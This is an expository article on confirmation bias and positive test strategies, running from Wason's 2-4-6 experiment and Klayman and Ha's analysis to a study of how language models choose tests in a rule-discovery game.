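# Confirmation bias and positive test strategies in language model agents doing experiments

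## How people and language model agents test hypotheses

Confirmation bias is a family of tendencies to favour an existing belief when choosing what to test, interpreting the results or revising the belief. A positive test strategy is the narrower habit of testing a hypothesis mostly on cases where it predicts "yes". Psychologists developed both ideas by watching people solve puzzles, and researchers now apply them to AI systems that run experiments. They ask whether such a system looks for results that could prove its hypothesis wrong or mostly runs tests that it predicts the hypothesis will pass. They also ask when the second habit is a mistake.

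How language model agents test hypotheses matters more as people do less of the laboratory work themselves. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where robots and AI work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports on a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that picks questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with minimal human intervention.

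*设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a Google agent that designs molecules and tests them on a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the agent judged that it had found a better molecule, but comparison with a control showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and the next round went better. Google's staff still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot, so a person might have caught the error anyway. Without a control or human supervision, the agent could have based its next experiments on a false result. An agent in biology also cannot easily make up for badly chosen tests by running thousands more. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution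 takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

### Agents and the experimental loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act on what it writes. At a developer conference in 2025, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison, who recorded the phrase, later settled on a similar definition, which adds that the tools are used to achieve a goal and that the loop is bounded. A tool can be a search engine, a code interpreter or a robot arm. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding program (the scaffold) carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or the scaffold stops it.

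*Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie's review of the psychology, divides the process of finding something out into generating a hypothesis, testing it and evaluating it. For agents, it helps to divide the process into five steps. The agent forms a hypothesis, chooses a test, reads the result, keeps or revises its view, and decides whether to stop. A physician follows the same steps when she suspects an illness from the symptoms, orders a blood test, reads the result, becomes more or less confident, and then either treats the patient or orders another test.

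The steps are worth separating because a wrong conclusion can come from an error in any of them. The physician may never have thought of the right illness. She may have ordered a test that comes back positive for several illnesses, or misread the result of a good test.

### Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1960) tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. Each saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and learned that they fit a simple rule about the relation between any three numbers. To discover the rule, participants wrote down new sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and the experimenter told them whether each set fit. Earlier sets and answers stayed in view on a record sheet, so participants didn't have to remember them. Participants were asked to announce a rule only when they felt highly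 confident. If the announced rule was wrong, they continued until they found the right one, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

The hidden rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but the example 2-4-6 suggests a more specific rule, such as "numbers going up by two". The hypothesis set (H) contains the triples that fit the participant's hypothesis, and the target set (T) contains the triples that fit the hidden rule. A positive test is a triple inside H, such as 8-10-12, and a negative test is a triple outside H, such as 2-4-7. Every triple that goes up by two is also increasing, so here H lies wholly inside T and every positive test gets a "yes". There are infinitely many such triples, so a participant can keep getting "yes" answers indefinitely without finding out that the hypothesis is too narrow.

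Only a negative test that gets a "yes" can refute the hypothesis. As Wason pointed out, a "no" on such a test cannot. For example, the triple 6-4-2 gets a "no" because it breaks the hidden rule, but it also breaks "going up by two", so the hypothesis predicts the same answer.

Six participants announced the right rule on their first try. Another 22 first announced a wrong one, most often "increasing in intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. Those who were right on their first try had tested differently from those who were wrong.

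| Before the first announcement | Right (6 people) | Wrong (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean I:C ratio | 1.79 | 0.24 |
| Mean number of triples tried | 8.0 | 3.68 |
| Mean share of triples answered "no" | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The I:C ratio is the number of incompatible (negative) tests divided by the number of compatible (positive) ones, so a value below 1 means more positive tests than negative ones. Of the 22 participants who were wrong, 15 never tried a triple that conflicted with any reason they had written down. Eighteen of the 22 announced a rule that included the reason they had given for their first triple.

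Wason computed the ratio more loosely than this short definition suggests, comparing each written reason with the triple it accompanied and with every later triple. One first-year student tried 8-10-12 ("two added each time"), then 14-16-18 and 20-22-24 (both "even numbers in order of magnitude"), then 1-3-5 ("two added to preceding number"). Her last triple conflicts with the two earlier reasons about even numbers. Counting each pairing once gives eight compatible and two incompatible, a ratio of 0.25, although her stated reasons give no sign that she expected any of the four triples to fail. A participant who keeps changing ideas over a long record can therefore get a high ratio without trying to refute anything, which may explain part of the gap between 1.79 and 0.24. The difference was statistically strong (p = 0.0002), but one of the two groups had only six people.

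Being told they were wrong helped most of them. Of the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, ten gave the right rule at their second, and by the end 21 of the 29 participants had found it, according to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the game for language models. Between the two announcements, those who were right the second time had a mean ratio of 0.50 and those who were wrong again had 0.19, but the difference fell just short of significance.

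In the paper's written records, a 25-year-old third-year student began with "even numbers" in various spacings, tried 6-4-2 and got a "no", then gradually broadened her hypothesis while testing 8-54-98 and 1-17-23. She announced "ascending numbers" after nine minutes and nine triples. A 19-year-old student tried three sets that went up by two, wrote that the numbers "can hardly have any other connection", and announced a progression of adding two. When told this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. When told this was wrong too, she proposed that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, which is algebraically the same as her previous rule. She gave up after 45 minutes. Wason likened such rewording to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording.

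Wason considered whether participants had announced wrong rules they didn't believe just so they could leave, but he thought this unlikely because they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. He took more seriously the possibility that they assumed only one rule could fit, as in a school number-series puzzle. That could explain the 13 people who announced a single wrong rule, but it less easily explains the nine who announced two or more, since they had already learned that other rules fit 2-4-6.

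Another objection is that a triple alone doesn't show what the participant intended. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be hoping to confirm "numbers going up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". N. E. Wetherick made this point in an early reply to Wason, which Nickerson (1998) recounts in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the field. Wason answered with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants clearly understood the idea of refuting a rule and many did not. Klayman and Ha (1987) took the dispute over Wason's game further in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, arguing that positive testing is often a sound habit outside the game.

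### Popper's asymmetry and the four cards

Wason took his standard of good testing from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argues that observations can refute a universal statement but never verify one. No number of white swans entitles us to conclude that all swans are white, but a single swan of another colour contradicts the claim. A theory that survives severe tests therefore has only provisional support.

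Popper admitted that a determined believer can always escape a result that contradicts the hypothesis by adding a special assumption, changing a definition or simply refusing to accept the observation. He therefore defined scientific method to rule out such moves. Refutation then depends partly on the tester's conduct, because even a well-chosen test achieves little if the tester explains the result away.

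Wason's second famous puzzle, the selection task of 1966, gives participants a rule, so they only have to choose how to test it. In the version Nickerson describes, there are four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to find out whether, among these four, every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

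The correct choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would refute the statement. Nothing behind the B could refute it, because the statement doesn't cover consonants, and nothing behind the 4 could, because either a vowel or a consonant would fit. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, and few think of the 7. They do much better when the puzzle uses familiar situations or asks whether someone has broken a social rule.

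Nickerson shows that people's card choices are not evidence that they avoid tests that could prove them wrong. The A card could refute the statement, and people readily choose it. Someone bent on avoiding refutation would turn over only the B and the 4. People may well pick the A because they hope to find an even number, but it is a good test whatever their motive.

The correct answer also depends on the statement being only about these four cards. Looking at ravens is a sensible way to test the claim that all ravens are black. Checking that none of the world's non-black objects is a raven is the equivalent of turning over the 7, and almost all of that effort would be wasted.

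### Three meanings of confirmation bias

Psychologists came to call Wason's finding confirmation bias, and then used the term for many other things. Nickerson treats it as a general concept that covers several more specific ones, three of which match steps in the experimental loop.

People can be biased in how they choose tests. For example, someone about to meet a stranger with a reputation for being outgoing might ask which parties she has enjoyed lately, but not how she likes an evening alone. In experiments, people asked to check whether somebody was an extrovert favoured questions to which a "yes" would look like strong confirmation. An introvert would give much the same answer to some of those questions, so the asker hears support whether or not the person is an extrovert.

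People can interpret results in a biased way even when they didn't choose the test. In a study that Nickerson reports, John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same video of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off home rated her performance above grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below.

People are also reluctant to revise their beliefs. For example, a teacher might decide in the first week that a pupil is gifted and still think so after a term of poor marks. Lee Ross and colleagues asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fakes and gave them feedback on how well they were doing, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Even after the researchers explained that the feedback had nothing to do with the answers, participants who had received flattering feedback still rated their ability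 at the task higher than the others rated theirs.

These tendencies seem to go together only loosely, so a person who avoids one may still have the others. In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, Teovanović and Berthet gave 200 people nine tasks, using Wason's two puzzles and an interview exercise to measure bias in searching for, weighing and remembering information. The average correlation between bias scores was 0.22. A statistical model with three related factors, one for each mental process, fitted the data better than a model with a single general bias. However, some of the measures were noisy, which by itself lowers correlations, and none of the tasks directly tested reluctance to revise.

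These tendencies are not always errors. McKenzie notes that it can be reasonable to distrust evidence against a well-supported belief. For example, someone who hears that the Earth is cone-shaped should probably doubt the informant first. One-sided testing need not mislead either, if the tester allows for it when drawing a conclusion. A participant in Wason's game who had tried only 8-10-12 and 14-16-18 could have reasoned that a broader rule would have produced the same two answers, and held off on announcing a rule. On McKenzie's reading, participants went wrong by not making that allowance.

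## When a positive test can prove a hypothesis wrong

Wason picked a hidden rule for which positive tests could never refute the hypothesis that most participants started with. In many other problems, a positive test can refute a wrong hypothesis and is often more likely to do so than a negative test. Klayman and Ha showed that this depends on how the hypothesis set H relates to the target set T.

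### Five relations between H and T

A player who has seen 2-4-6 might hypothesize that the rule is "going up by two". Klayman and Ha distinguish five ways a hypothesis (H) can relate to the true rule (T), and the relationship determines which tests can refute the hypothesis.

| Relation | Example of a hidden rule | Positive test that refutes | Negative test that refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and T identical | going up by two | none | none |
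| H inside T | increasing | none | 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
| H around T | even numbers going up by two | 1-3-5 gets a "no" | none |
| H and T overlap | three even numbers | 1-3-5 gets a "no" | 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| H and T disjoint | decreasing | 8-10-12 gets a "no" | 6-4-2 gets a "yes" |

When H contains T, the hypothesis is too broad, and a player who runs only negative tests can't discover this, just as Wason's participants couldn't discover their error with only positive tests. Any triple that doesn't go up by two also breaks the hidden rule, so every answer is the "no" that the hypothesis predicts. H and T can't be disjoint in Wason's game, because 2-4-6 belongs to both, but they could be for a scientist whose first observation was a mistake. When H and T are identical, the player can't be certain of it without testing every possible case.

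Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual advertising would work, more commercials will keep succeeding, and only something like a magazine advertisement can show that the hypothesis is too narrow. If only prime-time commercials work, the magazine advertisement will fail as expected, and the manufacturer has to run a daytime commercial to find the error. If humour is what works, either a serious commercial that fails or a funny radio advertisement that succeeds would show that the hypothesis is wrong.

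Too-narrow hypotheses matter outside games, but they are easy to confuse with too-broad ones. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), which presents a set of rule-discovery games for language models, compares the too-narrow case to Newtonian mechanics, which turned out to be a special case of relativity. The comparison is loose, because Newton's theory also made predictions about Mercury's orbit, and astronomers found that Mercury didn't quite follow them. The theory covered Mercury, so this was closer to a positive test refuting a too-broad hypothesis.

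"Trying to disconfirm a hypothesis" can therefore mean either testing cases where the hypothesis predicts "no" or running the tests most likely to contradict it. The two are the same in Wason's game, and Klayman and Ha think that confusing them contributed to the dispute between Wason and Wetherick. Popper advised running the tests most likely to contradict a hypothesis, and these may be positive tests.

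### Which test is more likely to refute

A tester can't know which of the five relations holds without already knowing T. But the tester can often estimate how common the property is, and that estimate gives some guidance about which test to prefer.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, H and T contain 100 each, and 60 cases belong to both. Then 40 cases fit the hypothesis but lack the property, and another 40 have the property but don't fit the hypothesis. A positive test on a random case from H has a 40 in 100 chance of refuting the hypothesis. A negative test on a random case from outside H has a 40 in 900 chance, or about 4%. The positive test is nine times as likely to refute the hypothesis because H contains as many errors as the rest of the cases but is one-ninth the size.

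In general, a positive test refutes with probability P(not T | H), the share of cases inside H that lack the property. A negative test refutes with probability P(T | not H), the share of cases outside H that have it. If H covers a share h of all cases and T covers a share t, Klayman and Ha show that

P(not T | H) = 1 − t/h + ((1 − h)/h) × P(T | not H).

When the two sets are equally large, t/h is 1 and the first two terms cancel. The positive test is then (1 − h)/h times as likely to refute the hypothesis as the negative test. This ratio is 99 when h is 0.01, 9 when h is 0.1, and 1 when h is 0.5. When h is above 0.5, the negative test is more likely to refute the hypothesis. The ratio doesn't depend on how much H and T overlap, as long as the hypothesis makes some errors.

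Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate rare things, such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of the population. They also think that a tester's hypothesis will usually cover about the right number of cases, because few people would take seriously a theory of schizophrenia that applied to half of humanity. Even Wason's rule, that the numbers must increase, covers only about a sixth of all triples, because three different numbers can appear in six orders and only one of them is increasing.

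This result depends heavily on the assumption that H and T are the same size, though. If H is larger than T but covers no more than half of all cases, the positive test keeps its advantage. If H is smaller than T, which test is more likely to refute H depends on how much they overlap, and if H lies entirely within T, a positive test can't refute it. "Going up by two" covers a tiny share of triples, so a random negative test in Wason's game refutes it about one time in six. Three such tests have a 42% chance of refuting it at least once.

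These probabilities also apply only to cases picked at random, and a good experimenter doesn't pick at random. Someone who suspects that the spacing of the numbers is irrelevant can test 2-4-7 right away. The formulas show how common errors are inside and outside H, but not which cases will expose them.

Sometimes a tester can start from cases already known to have the property and check whether they fit the hypothesis. A meteorologist with a theory about tornadoes can look up days when tornadoes struck and see whether the supposed conditions were present. This finds the same errors as a negative test, and finds them more easily when the property is rare. In the example with 1,000 cases, the same 40 errors can be found among the 100 known members of T or among the 900 cases outside H. Klayman and Ha count this as part of the positive test strategy, and it partly makes up for the strategy's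 weakness with narrow hypotheses. Wason's participants couldn't ask for more examples of his rule, though a few random ones would almost certainly have ruled out "going up by two".

The choice of test also depends on which errors matter. Klayman and Ha mention a personnel director who worries more about hiring incompetent people than about missing good ones. The director should therefore check whether the applicants judged competent really are. With a serious infectious disease, missing a real case is worse than a false alarm, so doctors should look for infections among the people who tested negative.

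### Measuring a test in bits

Refutation is a crude measure of what a test achieves because it ignores how the result affects the other hypotheses. Expected information gain accounts for all of them. The tester lists the candidate hypotheses, gives each a probability, and works out how much a test is expected to reduce the uncertainty over the whole list. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, so a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

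Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6 a player gives "going up by two" a probability of 0.5, "increasing" 0.3 and "all even" 0.2. The uncertainty is 1.485 bits. If the player tests 1-3-5, the first two rules predict "yes" and "all even" predicts "no". A "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and would leave the first two rules with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 and an uncertainty of 0.954 bits. A "no" has a probability of 0.2 and would leave only "all even", with no uncertainty. The average uncertainty after the test is 0.8 × 0.954, or 0.764 bits, so the expected gain is 0.72 bits.

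The same calculation for other triples gives these values:

| Triple | Test of "going up by two" | Rules that predict "yes" | Chance of "yes" | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | positive | all three | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1-3-5 | positive | going up by two, increasing | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 7-5-1 | negative | none | 0 | 0 |
| 6-4-2 | negative | all even | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 1-2-3 | negative | increasing | 0.3 | 0.88 |
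| 2-4-8 | negative | increasing, all even | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The triples 8-10-12 and 1-3-5 are both positive tests of the leading hypothesis, but 8-10-12 is worthless, while 1-3-5 is nearly as good as 1-2-3. Negative tests range from worthless to the best on the list, 2-4-8. That triple is the best test because the rules that predict "yes" have the same total probability as the rule that predicts "no".

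In this example, the tests most likely to refute the leading hypothesis are also the most informative. This is always true when answers are reliable and the leading hypothesis has a probability of at least 0.5, but it can fail when that probability is lower. Suppose a tester favours one of ten equally likely hypotheses. If the favoured hypothesis predicts one result and the other nine predict the opposite, the test has a 90% chance of refuting it but provides only 0.47 bits of information on average, because the usual result eliminates just one hypothesis. A test that splits the ten into two groups of five has only a 50% chance of refuting the favoured hypothesis but provides a full bit. Following Popper's advice exactly can therefore lead a tester to choose the less informative experiment.

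How much a player learns from a triple also depends on the list of possible rules. A player who is sure that one of the three rules is right learns nothing from 8-10-12. If "numbers below seven" were also on the list, the same triple would test it.

### Rational accounts of positive testing

Several later papers defend positive testing as a sensible response to the problems people usually face. Each relies on assumptions that can fail in Wason's game or some other ordinary problem.

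*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) uses expected information gain to explain why people choose the "wrong" cards in Wason's selection task. It illustrates the problem with the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. An investigator could ask people who ate tripe or avoided it how they feel, or ask sick or well people what they ate. A tripe eater corresponds to the card with the vowel, a sick person to the even number and a well person to the odd number. As in the card puzzle, only tripe eaters and well people could refute the claim.

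Oaksford and Chater compare the claim that everyone who eats tripe feels sick with the alternative that tripe and sickness are unrelated. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely initially, a tenth of people eat tripe, and a tenth of those who avoid it feel sick anyway. By their formulas, questioning a tripe eater gives 0.76 bits of information on average, a sick person 0.16, a well person 0.05, and a tripe avoider none. The sick person is a better choice than the well one because so few people eat tripe. Finding that a sick person had eaten it would be striking, whereas a well person probably doesn't eat it whether or not the claim is true.

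People choose cards in the same order of preference. Oaksford and Chater gathered 34 versions of the abstract card task, with 845 participants in total. On average, 89% of participants chose the card that corresponds to the tripe eater, 62% the sick person, 25% the well person and 16% the tripe avoider.

The account fails when the properties are common. If half of people eat tripe and half of those who avoid it feel sick anyway, questioning the sick person is expected to yield only 0.02 bits of information, compared with 0.31 bits from questioning the well person. The account also treats the cards as samples from a larger population, whereas Wason's puzzle concerns only the four cards themselves.

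Oaksford and Chater's analysis covers only claims of the form "if p, then q", and Klayman and Ha's calculations apply to one hypothesis at a time. In *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) instead asked how someone should search for the true rule among many. If the searcher can see every candidate rule and all are equally likely, the best question is one to which half the rules predict "yes", because either answer eliminates half of them. This is still the best question when as many as 10% of cases are exceptions to the true rule. People search this way in simple guessing games. Most start with 50 when asked to find a number up to 100 using "greater than or less than" questions.

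In harder problems, people have only a few of the possible rules in mind. Navarro and Perfors assume that most rules are sparse, meaning that they fit fewer than half of all cases. A case picked at random will then fit too few of the possible rules to split them evenly. Picking a case that fits the rules already in mind brings the split closer to even, even though the person knows nothing about the other rules.

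*Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* (Perfors and Navarro, 2009) simulated a learner facing 128 rules, each of which fitted about a fifth of the cases. The learner could think about seven rules at a time. A case that fits all seven will also fit about 24 of the other 121, so about 31 rules predict "yes". If a case fits none of the seven, only about 24 rules predict "yes". Both are far from the ideal even split of 64, but the first test gives about 0.80 bits of information and the second about 0.70. This advantage is modest on a single test but adds up over many. Learners who used positive tests found the rule much sooner than those who used negative tests, and learners who tried to split the seven rules in half did slightly better still.

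Positive tests become less useful as the search goes on. When only seven rules remain and the learner has all of them in mind, the learner gains nothing from testing a case that fits all seven, just as the player with three rules gained nothing from testing 8-10-12. The best strategy in the simulation therefore began with positive tests and moved towards cases that fit some of the remaining rules but not others.

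Rules don't have to be sparse. Every sparse rule, such as "prime numbers", has an opposite that isn't sparse, such as "numbers that are not prime". But people seem to think mostly of sparse rules. Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, and the 70 different rules these people listed were very sparse on the whole. Navarro and Perfors suggest that people favor sparse rules because they like categories whose members resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. It is easier to find a few things that are unusually alike than to find many.

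A more serious limit for Wason's game is that the analysis treats the rules as independent, so that whether a case fits one rule gives no clue about whether it fits another. Wason's rules are nested, so a triple that goes up by two also fits "increasing", "three different numbers" and every other rule that covers all such triples. Positive tests of the narrow rule will never eliminate any of these wider rules, however many of them the player has failed to think of.

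Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, proved that positive testing is optimal for a narrower class of problems, where each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event in a sequence. Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 6 and a player may ask whether a particular number comes next. If the player's favourite hypothesis predicts 8, asking about 8 will refute it whenever it is wrong, while asking about 10 will refute it only if the next number is 10. So the positive test is always at least as likely to refute the hypothesis. It also has at least as high an expected information gain, as long as the player is testing the hypothesis they think most probable.

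This proviso is one of two assumptions that Austerweil and Griffiths make about people. The other is that people predict the next event in a way that fits Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for updating probabilities on evidence. Their four experiments supported both assumptions. A later student project didn't reproduce the finding that changing the prior probability of the rules changes which hypotheses people test. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the project under *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, but classes its outcome as uninformative, and the project departed from the original design. The proof doesn't depend on these results, because it concerns what a tester who meets the assumptions should do.

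The proof doesn't apply to Wason's original game, because each of his rules allows a huge number of triples. When one hypothesis allows everything another does and more, a "yes" no longer distinguishes between them.

### Noisy results and early hypotheses

In Wason's game the experimenter never gave a wrong answer, so one contrary result was enough to reject a rule. Real experiments can give wrong results, and hypotheses can have exceptions, so a contrary result is evidence against a hypothesis but doesn't disprove it on its own.

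Klayman and Ha deal with this by asking how far a test should be expected to move the tester's belief that the hypothesis is the best one available. For a positive test the expected change is

2 × (P(not T | H) − ε) × P(H is best),

where ε is the rate at which even the best possible hypothesis would fail such a test. The same formula holds for a negative test, with P(T | not H) and its own error rate. The tester should choose the test whose chance of failure is furthest above the unavoidable rate. This can reverse the preference for positive tests. If a positive test has a 30% chance of contradicting the hypothesis but 25 points of that is noise, it is worth less than a clean negative test with a 10% chance.

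The formula also applies to early-stage hypotheses, when the tester expects most predictions to fail. Suppose a researcher thinks that a new idea has a 10% chance of being the best available, expects 80% of its positive tests to fail, and knows that even the best idea would fail 5% of them. A failure lowers the probability that the idea is the best from 10% to about 0.6%, while a success raises it to 47.5%. A success moves the probability four times as far as a failure, but failures are four times as common, so the two outcomes contribute equally to the expected change in belief. Looking for a success at this stage is a reasonable way to find out whether the idea deserves more work.

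When hypotheses only make a result more or less likely, the best test is one whose result is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. McKenzie illustrates this with an invented planet that has equal numbers of two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos. A visitor who wants to know whether a creature is a Glom can ask it one question. There, 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle, while 72% of Gloms and 68% of Fizos play the harmonica. Asking about either trait is a positive test, since a Glom would probably answer "yes". But asking about gurgling provides about 0.15 bits of information on average, and asking about the harmonica only about 0.001. In experiments with such questions, people tend to pick the ones that separate the two kinds of creature well. They also have a weaker preference for questions that a Glom would answer with "yes", which does no harm when the alternatives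 are equally informative.

In *Confirmation bias in a simulated research environment* (1977), the psychologists Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney studied how people test hypotheses in a setting closer to real research. Participants watched particles move across a computer display and tried to work out the laws behind the movement. After forming a hypothesis, they chose between pairs of displays, one that would probably confirm it and one that would let them test alternatives. Most preferred the displays that would probably confirm it, and instructions to look for disconfirming evidence didn't change this. But participants who got a result that plainly contradicted a wrong hypothesis generally gave it up.

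The instructions may have failed because "try to disconfirm" doesn't tell people which experiment to run. A participant could follow it by testing a case where the hypothesis predicts "no", even if every plausible alternative also predicts "no". Navarro and Perfors also cite a 1978 follow-up by Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney as evidence that people do better if they look for confirmation first and disconfirmation later. This fits both the simulation with 128 rules and Klayman and Ha's formula. Someone who abandons every new hypothesis the first time it fails will discard some that needed only a small change.

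### Judging an agent's tests

Counting an agent's positive and negative tests is therefore not enough to show whether it tests well. Two agents that hold "going up by two" and run only positive tests would both have an I:C ratio of zero, even if one keeps trying triples like 8-10-12 while the other tries 1-3-5 and learns whether odd numbers are allowed. The ratio is informative when the judge already knows that the agent's hypothesis is too narrow, because then only negative tests can refute it. Bertolazzi and colleagues check this in their games by making the model state its hypothesis before each test and then labeling how H and T are related on that turn.

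A better standard is whether the tests separate the hypotheses that are still plausible given the results so far. A judge lists those hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the agent's test, and checks how far the predictions differ. If they all predict the same result, the test was a poor choice, whether it was a positive or a negative test. Repeating a test can be worthwhile when the equipment is noisy, because the hypotheses still predict different frequencies for the result. The judge should also compare the test with others the agent could have run with similar resources, since a weak test may be the best one available. An observer who knows the alternatives can apply this standard even when the agent has thought of only one hypothesis and so can't apply it itself.

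## Which tests models choose when they must discover a rule

Language models playing Wason's game mostly propose triples that fit their current guess, as his student participants did. Jhaveri and colleagues measured this in eleven model configurations and found that those running more negative tests tended to discover more rules. But an exception in their results makes it hard to attribute the failures to positive testing alone.

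### A game with many hidden rules

Wason used one rule and one starting triple, and his experiment is so famous that a model might answer "increasing numbers" from memory. Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model write ten sets of four rules about whole numbers between −99 and 100. They sent about a third of the sets back for correction, then replaced one rule in each set with one that people had proposed in earlier psychology studies.

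Every set has some triples that satisfy all four of its rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". A player who sees only this triple can't tell which of the four is the hidden rule, or whether it is some other rule.

The researchers kept four sets for the main test and used the rest for training and validation. Each test set had five starting triples, and each triple appeared in four episodes, once for each possible hidden rule, for a total of 80 episodes per configuration.

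In an episode, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes a triple, learns whether the triple fits the rule, and then guesses again, for 45 rounds. Unlike Wason's participants, it is never told whether a guess is right and never has to decide when to stop. An episode counts as solved if any guess is right, even if the model later drops it.

The model states a rule before each test, so software can label the test as positive or negative. A second language model turns the stated rule into a short Python function, which the researchers run on the proposed triple. If the stated rule is "the gaps strictly increase", the function returns True for 1-2-4, a positive test, and False for 1-3-5, a negative one. A third model judges whether each stated rule means the same as the hidden rule. One researcher checked 200 labels and 200 judgments by hand and agreed with 197 of the labels and 198 of the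 judgments.

The stated guess is a less reliable guide to the model's hypothesis. For 100 guesses by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the researchers had the model guess again ten times from the same point in the game. About 82% of the new guesses agreed with the original. The labels also don't show why a model picked a triple, so Wetherick's objection to Wason still applies. A model may propose a triple that breaks its stated rule either to challenge the rule or by mistake.

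### What the eleven configurations did

The study covered eight models, three of which ran in two modes. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the results with the baseline prompt, which closely follows Wason's instructions.

| Configuration | I:C ratio | Episodes solved by the first guess | Episodes solved after testing | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
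| *Without thinking* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 1 | 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 14 | 4 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 18 | 8 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37 | 4 | 13 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 9 | 0 | 11% |
| *With thinking* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 7 | 10 | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 10 | 17 | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 12 | 21 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 6 | 22 | 35% |
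| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 9 | 31 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 7 | 51 | 73% |

Every I:C ratio is below 1, so every configuration ran more positive tests than negative ones. A ratio of 0.14 means that about one test in eight was negative, and Gemini's 0.66 means about two in five. Random testing wouldn't produce such low ratios. A random triple breaks the rule "all odd" seven times out of eight, so a model that guessed this rule and tested random triples would have a ratio of about 7.

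GPT-4o solved nine episodes, all with its first guess, before testing any triples. In the other 71 episodes, it ran about 3,200 tests and never found the rule. Qwen3-14B without thinking had the highest ratio but found only four rules through testing.

The thinking models had particular trouble with rules about signs, such as "all negative" or "mixed signs". Gemini solved 6 of the 15 episodes with such rules, Qwen3-32B solved 4, and the other four models solved at most one each. All six models also had their lowest I:C ratios on these rules. One possible reason is that the starting triples had features more noticeable than their signs. Given 97, 67, 37, a model may well propose "primes" before "positive numbers", and if it then tests only primes, its tests won't show that other positive numbers fit too. The combination of few solved episodes and low I:C ratios supports the view that one-sided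 testing does harm, although a model stuck on the wrong idea for some other reason could produce the same results.

### Why thinking helped without more negative tests

Thinking raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models but sharply lowered their I:C ratios. For the 32B model, success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. These success rates understate the improvement, because the model made more lucky first guesses without thinking. Of the episodes its first guess didn't solve, it later solved 13% without thinking and 31% with it. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that thinking does not help by reducing confirmation bias.

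They also report that configurations with higher ratios succeed more often, both among models that think and those that don't. But these correlations include runs with two other prompts designed to reduce confirmation bias. In the eleven baseline runs alone, the correlation is only about 0.3, and without Gemini it is roughly zero. Gemini probably differs from the smaller models in many ways besides its choice of tests.

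Comparing episodes played by the same model gives somewhat better evidence. Gemini's ratio was 0.85 in the episodes it solved, counting tests up to the first right guess, and 0.56 in those it didn't. QwQ-32B's ratios were 0.66 and 0.31. But the two smaller Qwen3 models, with or without thinking, had lower ratios in the episodes they solved than in those they didn't.

The results are mixed partly because positive tests can be useful in this game. In a sample game in the paper's appendix, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal, tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, gets a "yes" both times and keeps its guess. Its mistake was to test only even numbers. Another positive test, 3-5-5, would have refuted the guess. A negative test such as 2-4-7 would not have, because it breaks both the guess and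 the hidden rule.

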